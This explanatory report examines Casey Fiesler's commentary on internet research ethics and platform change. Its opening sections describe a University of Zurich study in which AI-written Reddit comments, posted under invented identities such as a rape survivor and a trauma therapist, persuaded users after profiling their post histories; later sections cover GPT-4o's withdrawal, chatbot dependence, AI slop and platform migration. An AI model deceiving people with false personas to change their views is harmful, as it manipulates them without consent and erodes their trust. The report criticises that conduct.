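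The draft reports that personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with 3% for comments by human users. The personalized replies did better than about 99% of the human commenters in the comparison.

These figures need some caution. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest were later deleted. A delta records what a person says at the time, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. The results also don't separate the quality of the AI's arguments from the effect of its lies. A false story about surviving rape might be persuasive whoever wrote it. Profiling the posters, one of the most intrusive parts of the study, seems to have achieved almost nothing, because the difference between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error.

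### The ethics committee's advice

A University of Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. It called this study "exceptionally challenging". According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. They informed nobody until they had finished, and they broke the subreddit's rule against undisclosed AI. Their draft overstates the committee's advice by saying that the committee approved the study.

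The researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalized ones without going back to the committee, according to the CMV Mod Team's announcement, *META* (2025). The university later told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment afterward, so the researchers were responsible for it. If so, the university could not supervise the study its committee had reviewed.

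The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the project offered "important insights", the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators told their members about the project.

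Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands". Within days the researchers agreed not to publish. They had at first defended the study but later issued a "full and deeply felt apology". Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that they had permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a Zurich colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

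### Fiesler's objections and the researchers' defense

The headline of The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) quotes Amy Bruckman, a Georgia Tech professor who has co-written research with Fiesler. The article also quotes Fiesler, who was slightly milder on Bluesky, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". In the same post, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, she wrote that manipulating people through deception and without consent "is not 'low risk'", and that the reaction on Reddit was evidence of harm.

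The study's level of risk matters because it can determine whether researchers need consent. US federal rules let an ethics board waive consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also give participants the relevant information afterward. These rules did not bind the Swiss team, but Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, described similar conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

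Hurst defined low risk as the risk people face in daily life, and thought the fake trauma therapist had probably exceeded it. The researchers said that a team member had checked every comment for harm before posting. If so, somebody approved the rape survivor's story, which makes the check weak evidence of safety. If Fiesler's evidence of harm were dismissed because members became upset only once the moderators told them, any secret experiment would count as harmless as long as it stayed secret. Sarah Gilbert, a Cornell researcher and co-author of the 2024 Reddit review, said the study could do harm even if nobody was distressed, because members may stop trusting that they are talking to people, and the subreddit cannot work without that trust.

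The researchers' best argument was that the experiment had to be covert. They wrote that earlier studies used paid volunteers in artificial settings, and that people who know about an experiment do not behave as they would toward a real propagandist. This is a serious point, and academics who study misinformation accept that some deception is unavoidable. But they can tell people that they are in a study while disguising its purpose. Laboratory experiments had also found AI more persuasive than most people, as Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic. The Zurich team could reply that nobody knew whether those results would hold outside the laboratory, but it could still have approached the moderators first. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who did, though they would have refused this study. Their opposition may explain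 why the team did not ask, but it does not excuse that choice.

The university's letter about "important insights" came closest to an institutional defense. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception, but called informed consent a cornerstone of ethical research. Hurst said she would have required the moderators' authorization and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterward, but admitted she might not have foreseen the false identities. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, felt violated but thought the researchers were "well-meaning" and right about the dangers of AI.

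Fiesler compared the experiment with a 2012 study in which Facebook changed which posts by other people appeared in users' news feeds for a week, to learn whether happier or sadder posts affected what the users wrote. She told The Atlantic that the Facebook study paled beside the Zurich one, which "felt a lot more personal". The Zurich bots argued with individuals under false identities.

The Zurich study differs from the Bluesky dataset in the same way. Van Strien copied existing posts, which mainly raised questions about privacy, purpose and whether people could opt out. The Zurich team intervened in conversations, which would count as human subjects research under the US definition whether or not the forum was public. The study also raised the problems of data collection, because the team's software searched people's old posts to guess things they might not have disclosed. The moderators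 cited an OpenAI study as more ethical because it tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without manipulating anyone. By Fiesler's standard, OpenAI still needed to justify using the posts.

### Later rules and the SIGCHI column

The Zurich committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. These changes address the failure to consult the moderators, but not researchers who ignore non-binding advice or change their plans later. Reddit said it would do more to verify that its users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Verification may keep out bots, but it could also deter people who speak openly because they are anonymous, such as members of r/schizophrenia.

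Stricter university rules would also not affect most online experiments. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, called the Zurich study unethical but said companies were probably running many more such experiments with even less oversight. The coalition asked for laws requiring anyone who experiments on the public to disclose it. It also warned that companies use scandals like this one to justify shutting out independent researchers.

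In August 2025 Fiesler, Michael Zimmer and Jessica Vitak began a regular column on research ethics in the newsletter of SIGCHI, the human-computer interaction body whose ethics committee Fiesler used to chair. The first column, *The Ethics of Consent* (Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer, 2025), is about the r/changemyview case and relates it to questions the field was already discussing, including the use of bots in field experiments and how to inform participants after a very large study. That October she gave a keynote at a workshop in Bergen, Norway, on the ethics of research with online communities.

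The second column, *Ethics in Review* (Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak, 2025), turned to peer review, in which other academics judge a finished paper. It argued that ethical decisions should shape a study from its design onward. Reviewers can refuse to reward an unethical study, as the r/changemyview moderators wanted, but only after the researchers have run it.

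## AI-generated content, retired chatbots and the move to Bluesky

In the second half of 2025, reporters asked Fiesler about AI videos on YouTube, the withdrawal of a chatbot model and AI images on Pinterest. In each case, a company had made a decision about a service people relied on, and users who disliked it had to accept it or leave. Fiesler had studied that choice for years in her research on platform migration, the movement of a community from one online service to another. Her comments on the 2025 cases are brief, and she gave a fuller answer to whether people can leave in that earlier research.

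### YouTube's policy on "inauthentic" videos

YouTube shares advertising money with channels that have at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. It already refused to pay for "repetitious" videos. The Current reported that on 15 July 2025 YouTube renamed this rule to refer to "inauthentic content" and specified that this includes repetitive or mass-produced videos. Some outlets ran headlines calling the change a crackdown on AI slop.

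Fiesler disagreed, telling NPR in *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (Michigan Public, 2025) that nothing in the new wording explicitly singled out AI videos. She also thought it was unclear what the change would mean in practice. YouTube called it a minor update, and its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, said it clarified a rule about content that viewers often consider spam. The company had little reason to go further, since it was encouraging creators to use its own AI features, such as fake backgrounds.

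The rule depends on whether content is repetitive, and it is hard to say which AI channels it would affect. NPR interviewed Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old student in the Philippines who makes one or two AI videos a day about a kitten and its muscular father. The videos are formulaic, but he thinks up each one and spends an hour or two making it. He earned $9,000 in May 2025, more than a year's pay in the entry-level job he expects after graduating.

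The rule also covers only payments to creators. Since 2021 YouTube has allowed ads on videos from channels that don't qualify for a share of the money, so a slop video can carry ads even if its maker earns nothing. Bharadia (2025), in *AI-created videos are flooding YouTube, experts say*, reported that nine of the 100 fastest-growing channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated videos. Complaints seem to have continued after the change. In April 2026 the technology commentator Lauren Weinstein devoted a national radio report to the rise of AI slop on YouTube (Weinstein, 2026, *Script of my national radio report yesterday*).

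### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for most users. OpenAI did this partly to get rid of a confusing menu of models. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Old conversations reopened in the new model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other software to OpenAI's models.

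Many users were upset, and some said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. He later promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

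MIT Technology Review quoted Fiesler a week later in a story about users' grief. She had already discussed the problem on TikTok, starting from OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company wanted ChatGPT to stop giving direct answers to questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend. According to Willison's summary, Fiesler called this ethically complicated because a chatbot should be more careful with such questions, but people who already rely on its advice could suffer a loss if the company removes it without warning.

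Her argument supports withdrawing the model gradually more than keeping it. OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency*, the company's reasons were that GPT-5.2 had absorbed the older model's best traits and had stronger safeguards, and that GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of use. That was still an estimated 800,000 people. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that healthy users might be fine but that some could go through a grieving process. She also thought a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated people who wanted to practice their social skills.

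Events in China suggest that a warning helps less than one might hope. On 15 July 2026, at least two major services deleted the AI companions their users had created. New government rules took effect that day, forbidding services to induce emotional dependence and banning virtual partners for minors. 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). One, a graduate student, saw the notice on 3 July and spent the remaining days trying to save her companion. The official transfer tool did not work for her because someone else had created the character. Other users exported more than a million words of conversation to recreate their companions on their own computers, while some refused because they thought the copy would not be the same companion.

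GPT-4o's users had the same difficulty. A researcher named Lai found that few considered a rival service such as Gemini, according to The Decoder. One user said, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai recommended that companies offer continued access to old models, or ways to carry part of a relationship over to a new model.

One supporter of GPT-4o went further in October 2026 and asked OpenAI to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. The proposal, described in 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), did not include the training data or methods. Publishing the weights would free users from OpenAI's decisions, but it would also prevent the company from adding safeguards to the copies they ran. The model remains available only through the API, and that access is ending. OpenAI scheduled the oldest API version to end on 23 October 2026, and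 Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for the rest.

### AI images on Pinterest

By late 2025 many users of Pinterest, where people save images to themed boards, complained that AI-generated pictures were crowding out what they wanted. Briefly's *Pinterest is leaning hard into AI*, a digest of CNN's 22 November story, describes a 23-year-old who came across a picture of a one-eyed cat while looking for wallpaper, and another of a slice of cooked chicken with the seasoning inside it. Fiesler spoke to CNN for the story. Her home page gives only the subject of her comments, AI-generated content and Pinterest's policies on it, so her interview is better evidence of what reporters ask her about than of what she thinks.

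Pinterest chose to label AI images instead of banning them. Its technology chief, Matt Madrigal, said in a company statement that the aim was to help users "make more informed choices about the content they see". The label appears when someone opens an image. Pinterest also added a setting that reduces AI images in several categories. A writer for Aftermath found it deep in the profile menu, with AI content switched on by default, and still saw plenty of AI pictures after switching it off in every available category.

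In February 2026, 404 Media reported that the labels had also drawn complaints from users, who said Pinterest kept adding the "AI modified" tag to their pins. Pinterest said a person reviews appeals and corrects mistakes, but appealing takes up time that artists could spend making art. By then, Newser's *Pinterest Announces Layoffs, Shift to 'AI-Focused Roles'* had already reported that the company planned to cut up to 15% of its staff and move money toward AI products.

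None of this had driven users away in large numbers. CNN reported that 600 million people used Pinterest each month. In WIRED's *Pinterest Users Are Tired of All the AI Slop*, the writer Cory Doctorow suggested that new users may stay because they see no alternative, and long-standing ones because they hate the slop less than they love the boards they have built over years. Fiesler had used Doctorow's work to make a similar point about Twitter three years earlier.

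### Why people stay on a service they dislike

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. A week later, in an op-ed for The Conversation, Fiesler argued that a mass migration from Twitter would be "an uphill battle". Her main reason was network effects, meaning the value of a new service depends on who else uses it. People don't want to leave before their friends and end up alone, a situation that one person in her research had called a "game of chicken". For this reason, she wrote, services tend to die slowly.

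She also argued that a community that manages to move loses old posts and some members, and that its norms change to suit the new place. She saw "essentially zero chance" that anyone could rebuild the Twitter of that time elsewhere. Companies have no incentive to make leaving easier, which Doctorow had called "a hostage situation". But Fiesler ended with some encouragement, saying that communities can be resilient and that people who lose each other in a move sometimes meet again.

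The evidence came from a study of fans who write stories and make art about existing characters. For *Moving Across Lands*, Fiesler and Dym (2020) interviewed 28 users of Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site built by fans, and used the interviews to design a survey. In early 2018, they collected 1,886 valid responses from adults who had spent at least ten years in fandom. Participants listed the sites they had used and when, and explained why they had joined and left and what had gone wrong when they moved.

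| Problem when moving | People who reported it | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| People lost track of each other | 1,518 | 80% |
| The community lost members | 1,207 | 64% |
| Content disappeared | 1,141 | 60% |
| Norms or values changed | 1,092 | 58% |
| It was hard to fit into a new community | 1,066 | 57% |
| The new site was hard to learn | 814 | 43% |

The most useful case in the study is LiveJournal, a blogging site that deleted fans' journals without notice in 2007. Most participants who left it cited its policies as a reason. But use of the site did not fall noticeably until 2010 or 2011, after Tumblr and Archive of Our Own had become established. Fiesler and Dym concluded that a migration needs both a compelling reason to leave and a viable alternative. Many participants said they hated Tumblr but stayed because there was nowhere better to go.

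The study covers an unusually long period, but it relies on people's memories of which sites they used in which years. About 80% of respondents were women, two thirds lived in the United States, and most were still active fans. Fiesler and Dym acknowledged that they had probably missed people who gave up on fandom after a bad move, so the true losses may be worse than the table shows. Fiesler has also served since 2009 on the legal committee of the nonprofit that owns Archive of Our Own, which did very well in the study. Of more than 1,500 participants who had used the archive, only three had stopped. Her role doesn't make the finding wrong, since LiveJournal's decline appears in the same data, but other researchers might have looked harder for the archive's faults.

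Tkacz, Cámara-Menoyo and Zhang (2025) object more broadly in *Eventful migration* that researchers too often explain migrations by what pushes people out and what pulls them elsewhere, and pay too little attention to power and particular events. Fiesler's account leaves room for power and events, since a company's policies often drive people away, but it treats a new owner and an unpopular redesign as much the same kind of cause.

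Her account only partly fits Pinterest, because users may stay for their boards even if their friends leave. It fits GPT-4o even less, because someone who confides in a chatbot doesn't need to persuade anyone else to move first. Fans who left LiveJournal could find the same people on Tumblr, but GPT-4o users who leave OpenAI have nobody to rejoin elsewhere. The fans eventually built an archive on their own servers so that no company could sell it or close it down, and GPT-4o's supporters now propose the same kind of solution.

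### Fiesler's own move

"I'm not leaving Twitter anytime soon," Fiesler said in CU Boulder's *From #Freethebird to #Stayandfight*, an interview from the days after Musk bought Twitter. She liked the site because it let her talk to journalists, policymakers and the public as well as other academics. She was less happy about how well anger spread there and how pursuing a large audience had changed her own behavior.

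By May 2023 Fiesler was using both Twitter and Mastodon, a network of separately run servers that looks much like Twitter. On Mastodon, cfiesler (2023) asked people to take a survey about leaving Twitter or staying. She linked to a matching Twitter post and asked readers who were still there to share it. Slides from a 2022 talk carry a Twitter-style handle, but she criticized the Reddit experiment on Bluesky in April 2025. In June 2026 her home page listed Bluesky first and Mastodon second, followed by five other services, but did not list X, formerly Twitter.

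No dated statement of when or why Fiesler moved has turned up. She seems to have moved gradually, using more than one site for a time, as she and Dym had found fans did. The record doesn't show that she closed her Twitter account, or that any single decision by Musk made her stop using it.

### What academics did after 2022

Fiesler's op-ed named academics as one of the communities that might move more successfully than Twitter as a whole, because she had seen many of them organizing a move to Mastodon. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) reports that most researchers who moved did not stay active on Mastodon, and that most returned to Twitter. According to a summary of the paper, the study followed 7,542 early adopters for a year, during which the number of active users fell to about 2,400. Those who joined servers devoted to their own field were more likely to stay. People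 with a longer history on Twitter were more likely to give up on Mastodon, as one would expect if old connections keep people on a platform.

Fiesler and her colleagues had meanwhile run their own survey. Nicholson (2023) reported in *An Exploration of the Twitter to Mastodon Migration* that Musk's takeover commonly pushed people away from Twitter, while some of Mastodon's features attracted them. Fiesler later wrote that even among people who had joined Mastodon, the biggest challenge was finding and joining a server.

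She updated her forecast in July 2023, after Meta launched a rival called Threads. Writing again in The Conversation, she repeated the phrase "uphill battle" and added that Threads had an advantage because users could bring their connections from Instagram. Bluesky, which had required an invitation for its first year, opened to everyone in February 2024. It grew from three million users to 25.9 million by December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026).

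Fiesler explained the surge in another op-ed that month, announced in CU Boulder's *Bluesky isn’t the ‘new Twitter,’ but its resemblance is drawing millions* (2024). The US election and new terms about AI training had given many people reasons to leave X, and Bluesky looked and worked like the Twitter they remembered. (Users who had left over AI training may have been especially angry when a developer published a million Bluesky posts that November.) Bluesky's "starter packs", lists of people to follow, also made it easier for newcomers to rebuild their networks. Fiesler and Dym had recommended that sites help newcomers bring their connections with them.

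In the op-ed, which the Mississippi Free Press republished, Fiesler wrote that academic Twitter could now "partially reconstitute" itself, but she still did not expect a "new Twitter". X had more than 600 million monthly users, and Threads had nearly 300 million. All these figures date from late 2024. The number of people who have joined Bluesky does not show how many, academics or otherwise, were still posting in 2026. The Shiffman (2025) survey cannot establish how many scientists moved either, because Shiffman recruited some participants through a large personal following on both sites.

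Fiesler's 2022 forecast was right that leaving Twitter would be difficult and that no single site would replace it. It was less accurate about where academics might settle, although Bluesky was not yet a public service when Fiesler wrote it. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025), a study of 276,431 scholars on Twitter, also complicates the comparison to a game of chicken. In simple contagion, one contact's departure can be enough to prompt someone to leave. If most scholars left this way, fewer of them were waiting for a whole group of friends to move than Fiesler's account implies.

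The two-year delay between Musk's purchase and Bluesky's surge closely resembles LiveJournal's slow decline, and it supports the idea that people need somewhere to go as well as a reason to leave. But it is hard to tell beforehand which alternatives are viable. Mastodon was open, free and similar to Twitter in 2022, and thousands of academics thought it would be an adequate replacement. Fiesler and Dym's definition of "viable" includes whether enough other people move, so observers often can't apply it confidently until the migration has succeeded or failed.
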